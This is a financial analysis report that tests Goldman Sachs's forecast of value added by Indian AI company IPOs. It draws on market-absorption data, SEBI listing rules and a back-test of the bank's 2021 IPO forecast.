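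Indian shares have followed a somewhat different path. Seshadev Sahoo and Prabina Rajib studied 92 Indian IPOs from 2002 to 2006 in *After Market Pricing Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (2010). The shares beat the market by 47 per cent on the first day, measured from the IPO price. They then trailed the market during the first year and beat it after that. The sample is small and comes from a period when Indian shares were rising strongly, so it is only weak evidence that AI companies would recover from a poor first year.

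Zomato's shares recovered in a similar way. They closed 66 per cent above the IPO price of Rs 76 on their first day in July 2021, but a year later they cost less than Rs 50. At that price, Zomato was worth a little over twice its 2018 valuation, down from four times at the IPO (own calculation). By the end of 2024 the shares had risen above Rs 280.

Paytm's shares fell 27 per cent on their first day of trading in November 2021, from an IPO price of Rs 2,150, and did not recover. A year later they had lost about three quarters of their value. Two months before the IPO, Goldman Sachs (2021) had told clients that India's new technology companies could offer attractive returns "as long as they don't overpay for growth".

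## Can India's stock market absorb these listings?

Investors could probably pay for the AI listings, because companies usually sell only a small part of their shares in an IPO. If companies worth $50 billion to $100 billion in total sell 10 to 25 per cent of their shares over two to five years, investors would need $5 billion to $25 billion, or $1 billion to $12.5 billion a year (own calculation).

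Companies on India's main market raised Rs 1.76 lakh crore (about $20 billion) through IPOs in 2025 and Rs 1.55 lakh crore (about $16 billion) in the first ten months of 2026, according to IANS's *IPO fundraising jumps 25 pc in Jan–Oct in India* (2026). The AI listings would take between 5 and 62 per cent of the 2025 total each year. In a middle case, companies worth $75 billion would sell 15 per cent of their shares over three and a half years and take about 16 per cent (own calculation). Only the 62 per cent case looks hard to finance, since it would leave all other industries less than half of the usual sum.

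Investors also buy large amounts of stock outside IPOs, when listed companies issue more shares or big owners sell theirs in blocks. IANS's *IPOs in India hit record $12.5 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026) reported that the data company LSEG counted $40.8 billion of Indian share sales of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, even $12.5 billion would be less than a quarter of a full year's sales (own calculation).

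The individual offers would be large by Indian standards. A company that lists at $2.9 billion, the average the forecast implies, would raise about Rs 2,800 crore by selling a tenth of its shares, or about Rs 7,000 crore by selling a quarter. The average main-market IPO in 2026 raised Rs 1,490 crore. Reaching the low end of the forecast would take at least 18 listings at the $2.9 billion average.

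### The queue of companies waiting to list

The AI companies would join a long queue. In September 2026, the Association of Investment Bankers of India put planned main-market IPOs at Rs 3.86 lakh crore, about three and a half times the Rs 1.10 lakh crore companies had sold since January, according to Business Today's *India’s mainboard IPO pipeline hits Rs 3.86 lakh crore* (2026). At the January to October pace, the market would need about two years to absorb these IPOs. The AI listings would require another Rs 0.5 lakh crore to Rs 2.4 lakh crore (own calculation).

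Some of these companies may already be waiting to list. Business Today's *IPO rush to continue in 2026* (2026) lists Avaada Electro, which makes solar equipment, and Sembcorp Green Infra, which produces renewable power. Goldman Sachs counted a maker of solar panels among its listed AI enablers, so it could count companies like these as AI contenders.

Companies in the queue can still decide not to list. A company normally has 12 months to open its IPO after SEBI clears the documents, and many let the deadline pass when share prices fall. The queue is therefore a better guide to how many owners would like to sell than to how much stock investors will have to buy.

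### What happened to the two largest IPOs of 2026

The listings of NSE, the company that runs the National Stock Exchange, and Jio Platforms, the telecom and digital arm of Reliance Industries, tested how much stock investors could buy at once. The table combines figures from three IANS articles, *NSE shares end just 1.8 pc higher at 1,818 apiece after listing* (2026), *NSE makes muted Dalal Street debut at just 0.84 pc premium* (2026) and *Jio Platforms shares trade nearly flat after strong listing* (2026), and from MK's *Jio Platforms ends debut 27% up, m-cap tops Rs 13 lakh crore* (2026). We calculated the proportion of each company that was sold.

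| | NSE | Jio Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 24 September | 28 October |
| Size of the IPO | Rs 22,562 crore | Rs 30,213 crore |
| Part of the company sold | about 5% | about 3% |
| Demand for each share on offer | 5.71x | 22.19x |
| Demand from institutions | 12.68x | 70.55x |
| IPO price | Rs 1,785 | Rs 1,119 |
| First day's close | Rs 1,818 (+1.8%) | Rs 1,417 (+27%) |
| Market capitalisation on the first day | Rs 4.45 lakh crore | over Rs 13 lakh crore |

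NSE's IPO was entirely an offer for sale, meaning existing shareholders sold their shares and the company issued no new ones. All the shares on offer sold, but small investors bid for only 1.39 times the number set aside for them. In the unofficial "grey market", where people trade shares before they list, the premium over the IPO price fell from about Rs 145 to Rs 43 by the day before trading began.

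The demand multiples probably exclude shares already promised to anchor investors. Bids for NSE totalled Rs 90,287 crore, which is 5.71 times the value of the shares left after anchors take 30 per cent, but only four times the value of the full offer (own calculation).

Jio did far better a month later. It drew more than 10 million applications from individuals, which Khan (2026), in *Jio lists at 21% premium, becomes India’s second most valuable listed firm*, called a world first. Better timing probably helped, because the market had begun to recover. Jio also has 42 per cent of India's wireless subscribers, so millions of small investors already knew the company, an advantage that a designer of power chips for data centres can't count on.

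Jio was worth about $134 billion at the end of its first day of trading, more than the $100 billion top of Goldman Sachs's forecast, although investors had paid only about $3.1 billion for its shares (own calculation). Much of that value was already in the market through the shares of its listed parent, Reliance. Goldman Sachs can't have counted Jio among its 84 contenders, since Jio is worth more than all of them together.

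The two IPOs also make 2026 look stronger than it was for other companies. They brought in 32 per cent of the Rs 1.63 lakh crore that companies of all sizes raised between January and October. Without them, the total would be about Rs 1.10 lakh crore, 15 per cent less than the Rs 1.30 lakh crore raised in the same months of 2025 (own calculation). The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 total still includes that year's large IPOs. Still, a typical AI contender is more like the other 286 companies than like Jio or NSE.

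### The IPO market at the end of 2026

Only four IPOs closed in November, according to IANS's *India's IPO market set for busy December with over 20 companies* (2026). More than 20 companies then planned offers for December, the largest for Rs 7,600 crore. Business Today's *India IPO rush* (2026) put the December target at $3 billion or more and linked the rush to rising share prices and the return of foreign investors.

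A rush to list doesn't guarantee good prices. The average first-day premium fell from 24.4 per cent in August to 15.1 per cent in September, and the median fell from 21.3 to 5.9 per cent, according to LSEG. IANS's *Samvat 2082 sees India IPO fundraising hit record Rs 2.23 lakh crore* (2026) counted 375 IPOs in the Hindu calendar year that ended in November, a record year for money raised. Of these, 230 listed above their offer price, and the other 145, or 39 per cent, listed at or below it (own calculation).

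Companies planned to use 54 per cent of the proceeds from new shares in January to October to repay debt, up from about 20 per cent in 2025, and only 16 per cent for capital investment. Investors are evidently willing to buy shares in companies that borrowed to expand, which is encouraging for data centre operators. But an operator that uses its IPO proceeds to repay the debt on one data centre has to find money for the next one elsewhere.

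### Who buys the shares

Foreign institutions took 24 per cent of main-market IPOs in October 2026, according to SEBI figures in webindia123's *India leads global IPO market with 46 listings* (2026). Other institutions took 41 per cent, and non-institutional investors, mainly wealthy individuals and companies, took 19 per cent.

#### Household savings

Indian households buy many of their shares through mutual funds. A popular way to do this is a systematic investment plan (SIP), which moves a fixed sum from a saver's bank account into a fund every month. SIPs brought in Rs 32,160 crore in October 2026, 8.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Today's *Mutual fund SIP inflows slip marginally to Rs 32,160 crore in October* (2026). Twelve months at that rate would bring in Rs 3.86 lakh crore, about the size of the IPO queue (own calculation).

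The funds can't spend all of that on IPOs. Some of it goes into bonds, savers withdraw money from older investments, and fund managers also want shares in companies already listed. Mutual funds still bought a net Rs 4.7 lakh crore of Indian shares in the first ten months of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Mutual funds equity buying eases to 3-month low of ₹43,024 crore* (2026). The most expensive version of the AI forecast would need about Rs 1.2 lakh crore a year, or roughly a fifth of the funds' annual buying at that pace (own calculation).

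SIP inflows have held up well so far in a falling market. They reached a record Rs 32,490 crore in September 2026, according to IANS's *SIP inflows hit all-time high of Rs 32,490 crore in September* (2026), even though the Nifty 50 had lost about 14 per cent since January. Savers who choose each month whether to invest are less dependable. Total inflows to equity funds fell 14 per cent in October.

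A longer slump could still reduce payments into the monthly plans. In 2020, SIP payments fell from about Rs 8,600 crore in March, when the pandemic hit share prices, to about Rs 7,300 crore in November, well after prices had recovered. Households had lost income, and some stopped their plans. An AI company that waited for the crash to pass before listing could have faced weaker demand from funds.

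#### Insurers

Insurance companies, especially the state-controlled Life Insurance Corporation of India, invest their customers' premiums. Those premiums are due whether shares rise or fall, so insurers can keep buying when other investors stop. Published figures usually combine insurers with mutual funds as "domestic institutions", which makes insurers' purchases hard to track.

From November 1 to 28, domestic institutions sold a net Rs 55,454 crore of shares, while foreign institutions bought Rs 1,29,579 crore, according to IANS's *FII inflows in Indian markets reach Rs 1,29,579 crore in November* (2026). In Free Press Journal's *Foreign Investors Pour In ₹1.29 Lakh Crore* (2026), Sandeep Neema, who manages share investments at the Indian firm PL, saw this as a sign of a healthier two-way market. The sales also left domestic institutions with cash they could use for the December IPOs.

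#### Foreign investors

Foreign money is the least steady of the three. Overseas institutions were net sellers of Indian shares for 16 consecutive months, from July 2025 to October 2026, and withdrew Rs 6.32 lakh crore, according to IANS's *FIIs pump record Rs 1.01 lakh crore into Indian equities in November* (2026). IANS's *FPI inflows into Indian equities turn positive for 1st time in FY27* (2026) reported that they then put in a record Rs 1.56 lakh crore in November. That is about a quarter of what they had withdrawn (own calculation).

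Redseer found that foreign institutions were net sellers of existing Indian shares in three of the last four years but increased their IPO purchases over the same period. Their share of IPO money shrank only because domestic institutions increased their purchases faster.

That is reassuring for IPOs in general but less so for AI companies, because analysts attributed November's inflow partly to the fading appeal of the global AI trade.

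### Which AI companies are allowed to list

SEBI's Issue of Capital and Disclosure Requirements Regulations set out two routes to the main market. To take the first, a company must have made an operating profit in each of the last three years, averaging at least Rs 15 crore (about $1.5 million). It also needs at least Rs 3 crore of net tangible assets, such as buildings and equipment, and a net worth of at least Rs 1 crore in each of those years.

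A company that fails any of these tests can still list if it sells at least 75 per cent of the offer to institutions. If institutions buy less than that, it has to return everyone's money. SEBI reasons that professional investors can better judge a business without a record of profits.

To use the first route, a company that has changed its name within the past year must also have earned at least half of its latest full year's revenue from the activity that the new name suggests. A maker of security cameras that adds "AI" to its name shortly before an IPO would have to meet that test or persuade institutions to take three quarters of the offer.

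#### A model developer and a data centre operator

If a loss-making AI model developer and a profitable data centre operator each listed at a valuation of $2 billion and sold 10 per cent of their shares, each offer would be worth $200 million. The rules would divide the two offers very differently (own calculation).

| Buyers | Model developer | Data centre operator |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | at least $150 million | at most $100 million |
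| Wealthy individuals and companies | at most $30 million | at least $30 million |
| Small investors | at most $20 million | at least $70 million |

The developer depends on perhaps a few dozen fund managers. Even if a million small investors wanted its shares, as they wanted Jio's, their money could not replace the institutions' money. Sarvam would almost certainly need this route. Its revenue was Rs 29.1 crore in the year to March 2025, so an operating profit of Rs 15 crore would have required a margin above 50%.

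The data centre operator has a wider choice of buyers, provided it has been running long enough to show three years of operating profit. If its first profitable year ends in March 2027, it can't show three until its accounts for the year to March 2029 are ready. An operator with heavy debt can still pass the test, even if interest payments leave it with a net loss, because operating profit is calculated before interest.

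#### How much they have to sell

A company valued at between Rs 4,000 crore and Rs 50,000 crore when it lists, roughly $400 million to $5 billion, must offer at least 10 per cent of its shares. Most of the forecast's listings would probably fall in that range. Companies worth less than Rs 1,600 crore must offer 25 per cent. The very largest can offer much less, so Jio could sell only about 3 per cent.

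A company in the $400 million to $5 billion range must be at least 25 per cent publicly owned within three years of listing. The public means everyone except the promoters, who are the founders or parent company that control the business. Venture capital funds usually count as public shareholders, so a startup owned largely by such funds may meet the requirement on its first day. A data centre company controlled by a family business group might have to sell another 15 per cent, which investors would also have to pay for.

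#### When the other owners can sell

Lock-in rules stop existing owners from selling all their shares at once. Promoters must keep a 20 per cent stake in the company for 18 months, or for three years if most of the new money is for capital expenditure. The longer period would often apply to a data centre operator that lists to pay for construction. It would also apply to a model developer that spent the money mainly on its own processors, but not to one that rented computing power.

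Most other early shareholders have to wait six months. Certain venture capital and alternative investment funds registered in India can sell sooner if they have already held their shares for six months. Anchor investors can sell half their shares after 30 days and the rest after 90.

These later sales could require more cash than the IPOs. If funds own 40 per cent of the companies in the forecast and eventually sell everything at the listing price, buyers would need $20 billion to $40 billion, compared with $5 billion to $25 billion for the initial offers (own calculation). The sales could lower share prices, although the number of shares that count towards market capitalisation would not fall. A company that lists at 4x while only a tenth of its shares trade may not hold that value once its early backers start selling.

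### Why being ready to list matters

Redseer scores young, mostly technology-based companies on scale, growth, profitability, valuation and the quality of their management and controls. It compared the scores of 53 companies that had listed in India with their share returns since listing.

| Readiness score | Companies | Average return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 5 | +46% |
| 60 to 74 | 29 | +11% |
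| Below 60 | 19 | −6% |

The gap is large, but only five companies are in the top group, and one or two big winners could account for most of the group's return. The average return across all 53 companies is about 8 per cent a year (own calculation). Redseer writes that its index "reads what public markets consistently reward and builds those qualities into the bar". If it chose those qualities after seeing which shares had done well, high scores and high returns would go together even if the index couldn't predict returns. A fair test would use companies that list from now on.

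Redseer, a consultancy, also has a commercial interest in the finding that prepared companies earn much better returns. It sells help with IPO preparation and offers a call with its advisers on the same page as the index.

Other Redseer figures, which are harder to dismiss as marketing, show that demand for young companies' IPOs fell sharply even though a larger share of the companies were profitable. In the year to March 2022, four of the eight that listed were profitable, and the median IPO attracted bids for 83 times the shares on offer. In the year to March 2026, 14 of 20 were profitable, but the median had dropped to 20 times.

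Redseer says institutions now set prices against "listed comparables rather than the last private round". That fits poorly with a forecast that multiplies private valuations by four. If similar listed companies trade at 30 times profit, a company with $20 million of profit is worth about $600 million, whether its last private investors valued it at $150 million or $1 billion. It would list at 4 times its last private valuation in the first case and 0.6 times in the second (own calculation).

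### Successful companies that don't add to India's market

An Indian AI company could succeed without adding to India's market capitalisation. Goldman Sachs partly allows for this by assuming that at least half of the pool will not list. But each company that drops out of the expected 18 to 35 listings lowers the forecast by $2.9 billion on average, or about 6 per cent of its low end (own calculation).

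Indian AI companies could list abroad instead. Freshworks, a business software company founded in Chennai, went public on the American exchange Nasdaq in 2021 at a value of about $10 billion. American investors know software companies well and may pay more for an AI business with customers in the United States. But Indian rules allow companies registered in India to list directly in foreign currency only on exchanges in GIFT City, a financial centre in Gujarat. To list in the United States, a company would usually need a foreign parent, which many Indian startups have set up early on to attract American investors. Several have since moved their legal home back to India so that they could list there, often paying considerable tax to do so.

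A larger company can also buy the business. Walmart paid $16 billion for about 77 per cent of the online retailer Flipkart in 2018. Flipkart's early investors got their money, but the deal added no company to India's stock market. An acquisition by a company listed in India raises the market's value only if investors think the business is worth more than the buyer paid.

Some owners will prefer to stay private. Listed companies have to publish quarterly results and face public scrutiny, and their share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to the business. Funds that want to exit their investment can sell their stakes to other investors instead, as Apax did with part of its holding in Fractal seven months before Fractal's IPO. A model developer with years of losses ahead may find it easier to deal with a few patient private backers than with the institutions that would have to buy three quarters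 of the shares in its IPO.

Finally, a listed company may already own the business. Bharti Airtel can keep its data centre business, Nxtra, off the exchange, and Airtel's own shares should still rise as Nxtra becomes more valuable, so investors would gain from an AI boom in India without a new listing.

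## How did Goldman Sachs's similar forecast of 2021 turn out?

Goldman Sachs's 2021 forecast for Indian IPOs was close on the total value they would add, but not on which companies would list. In September 2021 the bank expected new listings to add nearly $400 billion to India's stock market within two to three years. They added about $300 billion in three years and about $380 billion by the end of 2024 (own calculation). Much of that came from established businesses, including a state-owned insurer and a carmaker, while most of the startups that had prompted the forecast were still private.

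Timothy Moe, the strategist behind the 2026 note, wrote the earlier paper with Sunil Koul and four colleagues. The full paper is public, so its method is easier to check than the 2026 forecast's.

### How the bank reached $400 billion

Goldman Sachs started with three groups of unlisted companies.

| Group | Companies | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| Unicorns, last valued at more than $1 billion | 67 | $215 billion |
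| Companies with at least $100 million of annual revenue | 59 | $320 billion |
| Companies that had announced an IPO or that the government planned to sell | 38 | $120 billion |

The groups add up to 164 companies worth $655 billion, but about 30 per cent of the second group were also unicorns. Without the double counting, the bank's total was about 150 companies worth more than $550 billion.

It then assumed that half of the first two groups would list, along with everything in the third. It also added 15 per cent, roughly the average amount by which Indian shares had risen above their IPO price on listing since 2004. The first two groups were worth about $430 billion after removing the overlap, so the sum is:

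($430 billion × ½ + $120 billion) × 1.15 = $385 billion

Goldman Sachs rounded this to "nearly US$400bn" and used about $390 billion elsewhere in the paper, so the arithmetic is consistent. The bank thought the result might be conservative, because recent technology IPOs had risen by much more than 15 per cent. It also showed how the total changed with different listing rates and premiums.

The calculation uses each company's private valuation as its IPO price, so it assumes that a company listing three years later would be worth the same as in September 2021.

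### The result in 2024 and in 2026

| Forecast of September 2021 | Late 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IPOs add nearly $400 billion in two to three years | about $300 billion by September, $380 billion by December | about $800 billion by early November |
| The market passes $5 trillion by 2024 | passed in mid-2024; $5.13 trillion at the end of the year | $4.76 trillion on 8 October; $5.31 trillion on 5 November |
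| India becomes the fifth-largest market | fifth in May, after a spell in fourth place in January | fifth in November, after falling behind Taiwan |
| Half of the 67 unicorns list | 7 by September, 9 by December | at least 14 |
| India's weight in the MSCI Emerging Markets Index reaches 14% by 2023 and over 15% by 2026 | almost 20% in July | below 11% at the end of May |

The IPO totals and unicorn counts are this report's own calculations. The IPO totals for 2024 are based on *Resilience fuels fundraising momentum!* (Duggad, Mistry and Agarawal, 2024), in which three analysts at the Indian broker Motilal Oswal estimated how much of India's market capitalisation came from each year's new listings.

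| Year | India's market capitalisation | Share from new listings | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Rs 267 lakh crore | 3.4% | $123 billion |
| 2022 | Rs 283 lakh crore | 2.8% | $101 billion |
| 2023 | Rs 366 lakh crore | 1.4% | $62 billion |
| 2024 (to mid-December) | Rs 459 lakh crore | 2.9% | $159 billion |

The dollar figures are this report's own calculations, using each year's average exchange rate. The 2.8 per cent for 2022 is an inference, made because the analysts' chart has no other figure large enough for that year, when the Life Insurance Corporation of India (LIC) alone listed at about 2 per cent of the market.

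The forecast covered September 2021 to September 2024, so only part of the value from 2021 and 2024 counts. If half of each of those two years' value fell inside the period, the total is about $300 billion. The total is about $260 billion if the share was a third and about $350 billion if it was two thirds, both still short of the forecast. Hyundai Motor India, Swiggy and the power producer NTPC Green then listed in the last three months of 2024, which took the total to about $380 billion (own calculation).

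By 2026 the total was far higher, but five years had passed instead of three. Uniqus' *India IPO Insights* (2025) put the value of companies listed since July 2021 at Rs 48 lakh crore ($540 billion) in December 2025. Listings in 2026 had added more than Rs 25 lakh crore by early November. Jio Platforms accounted for over half of that, though much of its value was already in the market.

#### The $5 trillion mark

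India's market first touched $5 trillion on 21 May 2024, although it closed that day at $4.97 trillion, according to The Week's *Market cap of BSE-listed firms hits USD 5-trillion milestone* (2024). By Bloomberg's figures, which The Edge Malaysia reported, it passed $5 trillion in June. Either way, Goldman Sachs was right. Companies listed on the National Stock Exchange ended the year worth $5.13 trillion, according to IANS's *NSE's market cap increased by 21 pc to Rs 438 lakh crore* (2024).

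The market has gained little in dollars since then. NSE's *Market Pulse January 2026* (2026) puts its value at $5.27 trillion at the end of 2025. The Tamil newspaper Dinamani reported a value of Rs 508 lakh crore on 12 November 2026, or about $5.4 trillion (own calculation).

India's rank depends as much on other countries' markets as on its own. Joshi (2024), in *India now has the world's fourth biggest equity market*, reported that India's market, at $4.33 trillion, overtook Hong Kong's, at $4.29 trillion, in January 2024 after a four-year slump in Hong Kong. In June 2026 India regained fifth place because shares in Taiwan and South Korea had fallen, according to Prokerala's *India's market regains fifth position globally as m-cap crosses $5 trillion*. Taiwan's market was then worth $4.97 trillion, so a small fall in Indian shares could have reversed the order, and India did later lose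 fifth place for a time. Goldman Sachs also counted the euro area and the Middle East as single markets, which the newspapers' rankings don't.

#### Rising prices added four times as much as IPOs

Most of the market's growth came from companies that were already listed. By Uniqus's count, Indian companies were worth Rs 229 lakh crore in July 2021 and Rs 465 lakh crore in December 2025. About 340 new listings accounted for Rs 48 lakh crore, or 20 per cent, of the increase. The other Rs 188 lakh crore came from companies already listed (own calculation).

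The Rs 48 lakh crore is what the new companies were worth in December 2025, so it includes their shares' gains and losses after listing. Uniqus advises companies on IPOs, but its figure agrees well with the Motilal Oswal analysts' yearly estimates.

The split looks similar in dollars. The market grew from $3.5 trillion when Goldman Sachs's paper came out to $5.13 trillion at the end of 2024. New listings supplied about 23 per cent of the increase, while the bank had expected about a quarter (own calculation). Without the new companies, the market would have ended 2024 at about $4.75 trillion, below $5 trillion. That assumes none of the money spent on their shares would have gone into older shares instead, though some surely would have.

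### The companies that did the listing

Goldman Sachs assumed that about half of the 67 unicorns would go public within three years. At least seven did so in India: Paytm, the cosmetics seller Nykaa, PB Fintech, the courier company Delhivery, the insurer Go Digit, Ola Electric and the children's retailer FirstCry. Swiggy and the trucking platform BlackBuck followed before the end of 2024. Groww, Lenskart, Meesho, Urban Company and Pine Labs listed in 2025, bringing the total to at least 14, or 21 per cent of the group, after a little over four years.

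The seven were worth about $46 billion at their IPO prices, and all 14 about $82 billion. The forecast needed about $108 billion from the unicorns, before the 15 per cent premium (own calculation, from IPO values reported at the time).

LIC, an insurer founded in 1956, added more market value towards the forecast than all 14 together had by September 2024. The government sold 3.5 per cent of it in May 2022 at a price that valued the whole company at almost $80 billion, a fifth of Goldman Sachs's $385 billion. The bank deserves some credit, since its paper named LIC as a company the government might sell. It probably did not count Hyundai Motor India or Bajaj Housing Finance, because its list drew on a database of companies backed by private investors.

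Technology companies contributed much less than expected. Goldman Sachs attributed nearly half the value of its 150 companies to technology-based "new economy" businesses. At that share, they would have added around $190 billion by 2024. All of India's listed "new-age" technology companies, a slightly different group, were worth only $143 billion in December 2025, according to Inc42's *New IPOs Push New Age Tech Stocks’ Total Market Cap* (2025). That total includes Zomato, which listed before the paper came out.

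NiftyTrader's *New-Age Tech Firms Double Market Share*, which relays an analysis by Moneycontrol, shows the same slow change. New-age companies' share of India's market capitalisation rose from 1.36 per cent in 2021 to 2.49 per cent in November 2025. Goldman Sachs had expected the new economy's share of the MSCI India index to rise from 5 per cent to at least 12 per cent in two to three years.

The 2021 total covered IPOs of every kind, so when the startups stayed private, insurers, lenders and carmakers made up the difference. Other companies can't make up a shortfall in AI listings unless Goldman Sachs or its readers stretch the definition of AI to include them.

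### Paytm

Paytm was the most prominent company in the 2021 forecast. When Deccan Herald reported on the paper, it named Paytm as one of the next companies in line after Zomato. Paytm's IPO in November 2021 raised Rs 18,300 crore, more than any previous Indian IPO.

Paytm was worth $18.7 billion at its IPO price, so the 2021 method would count it at $21.5 billion. The shares fell 27 per cent on their first day, which left the company worth about $13.6 billion. In January 2024 India's central bank ordered Paytm's banking affiliate to stop taking new deposits. By May the shares had fallen to about Rs 310, 86 per cent below the IPO price, and the company was worth roughly $2.4 billion (own calculation). That was about $19 billion less than the 2021 method would have counted, a shortfall equal to 5 per cent of the $385 billion forecast.

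Paytm was an extreme case. PB Fintech, which listed in the same week, had doubled in value to more than Rs 83,000 crore by November 2025, according to NiftyTrader. An investor who bought every large technology IPO of 2021 would have done much better than one who bought only Paytm.

Still, India's three biggest IPOs up to the end of 2024, Hyundai Motor India, LIC and Paytm, all closed below their IPO price on their first day. Uniqus found that shares rose by an average of 30 per cent on listing in 2024 and 10 per cent in 2025, so 15 per cent was a sensible guess for a typical IPO. But a forecast of total value depends mainly on the biggest companies, and 15 per cent was too high for them.

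### The two methods compared

Goldman Sachs added 15 per cent to private valuations in its 2021 forecast and multiplied them by four in its 2026 forecast. The 2026 method therefore produces about three and a half times as much market capitalisation for each dollar of private value that lists.

The bank's 2021 method would give a much smaller forecast for the AI companies. A quarter to a half of a $50 billion pool, plus 15 per cent, is $14 billion to $29 billion. In 2021 the bank in effect assumed that 61 per cent of its pool would list, because it included every announced IPO. At that rate, and with the same 15 per cent added, the AI companies would add $35 billion, still well below the forecast's low end of $50 billion (own calculation).

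The older method is too cautious about price, though, especially over five years, because companies usually grow while they wait to list, and investors would not fund them if they expected no growth. It would be fairer to assume that the AI companies gain value at the same rate as older listed companies. Uniqus found that those outside the ten largest grew by 15.6 per cent a year in rupees, which is about 12 per cent in dollars if the rupee loses 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a quarter of the pool would be worth $18 billion if it listed after two years, and half would be worth $51 billion if it listed after five (own calculation). The higher figure, from the most favourable case, only just reaches the low end of Goldman Sachs's range.

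The 67 unicorns of 2021 offer a test of both methods, because their later history is known.

| | Value the unicorns would add |
|---|---|
| 2021 method: half list, at 1.15x | $124 billion |
| 2026 method: a quarter to a half list, at 4x | $215–430 billion |
| Actual, to the end of 2025 | about $82 billion |

The 2021 method gives a total about 50 per cent above the actual figure, even allowing an extra year, and the 2026 method gives 2.6 to 5.2 times the actual figure (own calculation). The actual figure uses IPO prices and excludes 2026 listings, which would narrow the gap. One possible listing is the payments company PhonePe, which filed for an IPO in January 2026.

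It is a harsh test, because private valuations in September 2021 were near the peak of a boom. But AI funding in India was also booming when Goldman Sachs wrote the 2026 note, so the 2021 unicorns may be the closest precedent.

The low listing rate is just as worrying as the price. If 21 per cent of the AI pool listed, the same share as for the unicorns, the forecast would come to $42 billion even at four times the private valuations (own calculation).

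### Other forecasts of what Indian IPOs will add

Other firms have published larger estimates, but these cover IPOs of all kinds and longer periods. Motilal Oswal's *India's IPO boom could add $1.5 trillion to its market cap* (2025) reports an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies. Mint's *India IPOs to Add $3 tn Market Value* (2025) quotes Vishal Kampani, who runs the Indian financial group JM Financial.

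| Forecaster | Value added by IPOs | Period | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2021 | nearly $400 billion | 2–3 years | $130–200 billion | list of about 150 companies |
| JM Financial, July 2025 | $2–3 trillion | 10 years | $200–300 billion | Kampani's view |
| Jefferies, September 2025 | $1.3–1.5 trillion | 7–10 years | $130–214 billion | 15% of a projected $10 trillion market |
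| Goldman Sachs, 2026 (AI only) | $50–100 billion | 2–5 years | $10–50 billion | about 70 companies |

The yearly figures are this report's own calculations. By Uniqus's count, the 2024 listings and the 2025 listings each added about Rs 13.5 lakh crore, or some $155 billion. Jefferies therefore expects roughly the present pace to continue, while Kampani expects a faster one. Jefferies's forecast also depends on the whole market almost doubling to $10 trillion, because its 15 per cent would be worth less in a smaller market.

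Goldman Sachs's AI forecast equals 3 to 8 per cent of the Jefferies total but covers a shorter period. In the fastest case, $100 billion in two years, AI companies would account for between a quarter and two fifths of the value that Jefferies expects from IPOs each year (own calculation).

Redseer instead forecasts the total value of listed new-age companies, including those that have already gone public. It expects this to rise from about $150 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, according to Prokerala's *India's listed new‑age ecosystem could reach $1 trillion by 2030* (2026). Redseer based the projection on more than 300 past IPOs and its review of 1,400 companies. The group would have to grow by about 50 per cent a year (own calculation), through rising prices and new listings. Redseer puts the group at 4.6 per cent of India's market, but $150 billion is only about 3 per cent of a $5 trillion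 market.

Redseer also expects new-age companies to raise about $15 billion of the market's $40 billion in IPO proceeds in 2030, Business Today's *New age firms could account for 40% of India's IPO proceeds* (2026) reported. According to Uniqus's figures, IPOs in 2025 added nearly eight times as much market capitalisation as they raised. At that ratio, new-age companies would add about $115 billion in 2030 alone (own calculation). That is more than the $50 billion to $100 billion Goldman Sachs forecasts from AI listings, but Redseer is at least as optimistic as the bank, so its numbers can't confirm the forecast.

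### The banks' interest in IPOs

Like Goldman Sachs and Redseer, Jefferies and JM Financial earn money when companies go public.

Goldman Sachs's 2021 paper lists "substantial revenue opportunities for financial intermediaries" among the consequences of the IPO wave. The bank was already working on Paytm's IPO when the paper came out. Its *Track Record Information for Public Offerings* has an entry for Paytm's parent company, One 97 Communications, dated 16 July 2021, two months earlier. LIC, Ola Electric, Fractal and PhonePe appear later on the same list.

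The fees from AI listings alone would be small for Goldman Sachs, which has revenue of more than $50 billion a year. If the companies raised $8 billion to $15 billion and paid 2 per cent in fees, all the banks involved would share $160 million to $300 million over several years (own calculation, with an assumed fee). But a reputation for understanding Indian AI could bring in other business, and the founders of 84 private companies would probably welcome a forecast that their businesses will quadruple in value.

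#### Research on analysts' optimism

Several studies have found that analysts give more favourable ratings to companies that pay their employer. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared "buy" recommendations for American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. The shares recommended by the banks that had managed each IPO did worse afterwards than those recommended by other brokers.

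Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols found in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (1998) that analysts at the managing banks gave more favorable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than other analysts, but their near-term earnings forecasts were generally no higher. The public soon sees whether a near-term forecast was right, while few people check a five-year one. Goldman Sachs's forecast of a fourfold increase over two to five years is more like the long-term forecasts.

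#### Separation by rule

Banks reply that their research departments work independently. In 2003 ten American firms, including Goldman Sachs, which paid $110 million, settled charges that banking interests had influenced their research. The settlement required the firms to separate research from investment banking and stopped them from tying analysts' pay to banking revenue, although pay could still depend on the firm's overall results. Indian rules also require this separation.

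In the 2021 paper, Moe and Koul certify that the views are their own and that the firm's business interests did not influence them. According to the paper's disclosures, Goldman Sachs pays its analysts partly based on the firm's profits, which include investment banking revenue. The disclosures also state that some American restrictions, such as those on analysts' contact with the companies they cover, may not apply to analysts outside the United States, where Moe and Koul worked, in Singapore.

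The rules seem to have helped. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), Kadan, Madureira and colleagues compared American recommendations from before and after the reforms. After the reforms, analysts whose banks had business with a company were no longer more likely than others to be optimistic about it, but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations.

These studies cover recommendations on single companies, which can please or annoy a particular client. A forecast for a whole market has no such client, and Goldman Sachs has been willing to downgrade Indian shares even when banks had strong commercial reasons to sound enthusiastic. It cut its rating from "overweight" to "neutral" in October 2024, days after Hyundai's record IPO.

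The 2021 forecast doesn't look like a sales pitch either. Goldman based its 15 per cent premium on a long record of past IPOs, and its total was roughly 30 per cent too high after three years, which is a reasonable error for a forecast. The press accounts give no comparable record for the 4x in the AI forecast, so readers have to take more on trust from a bank that would profit from the listings.
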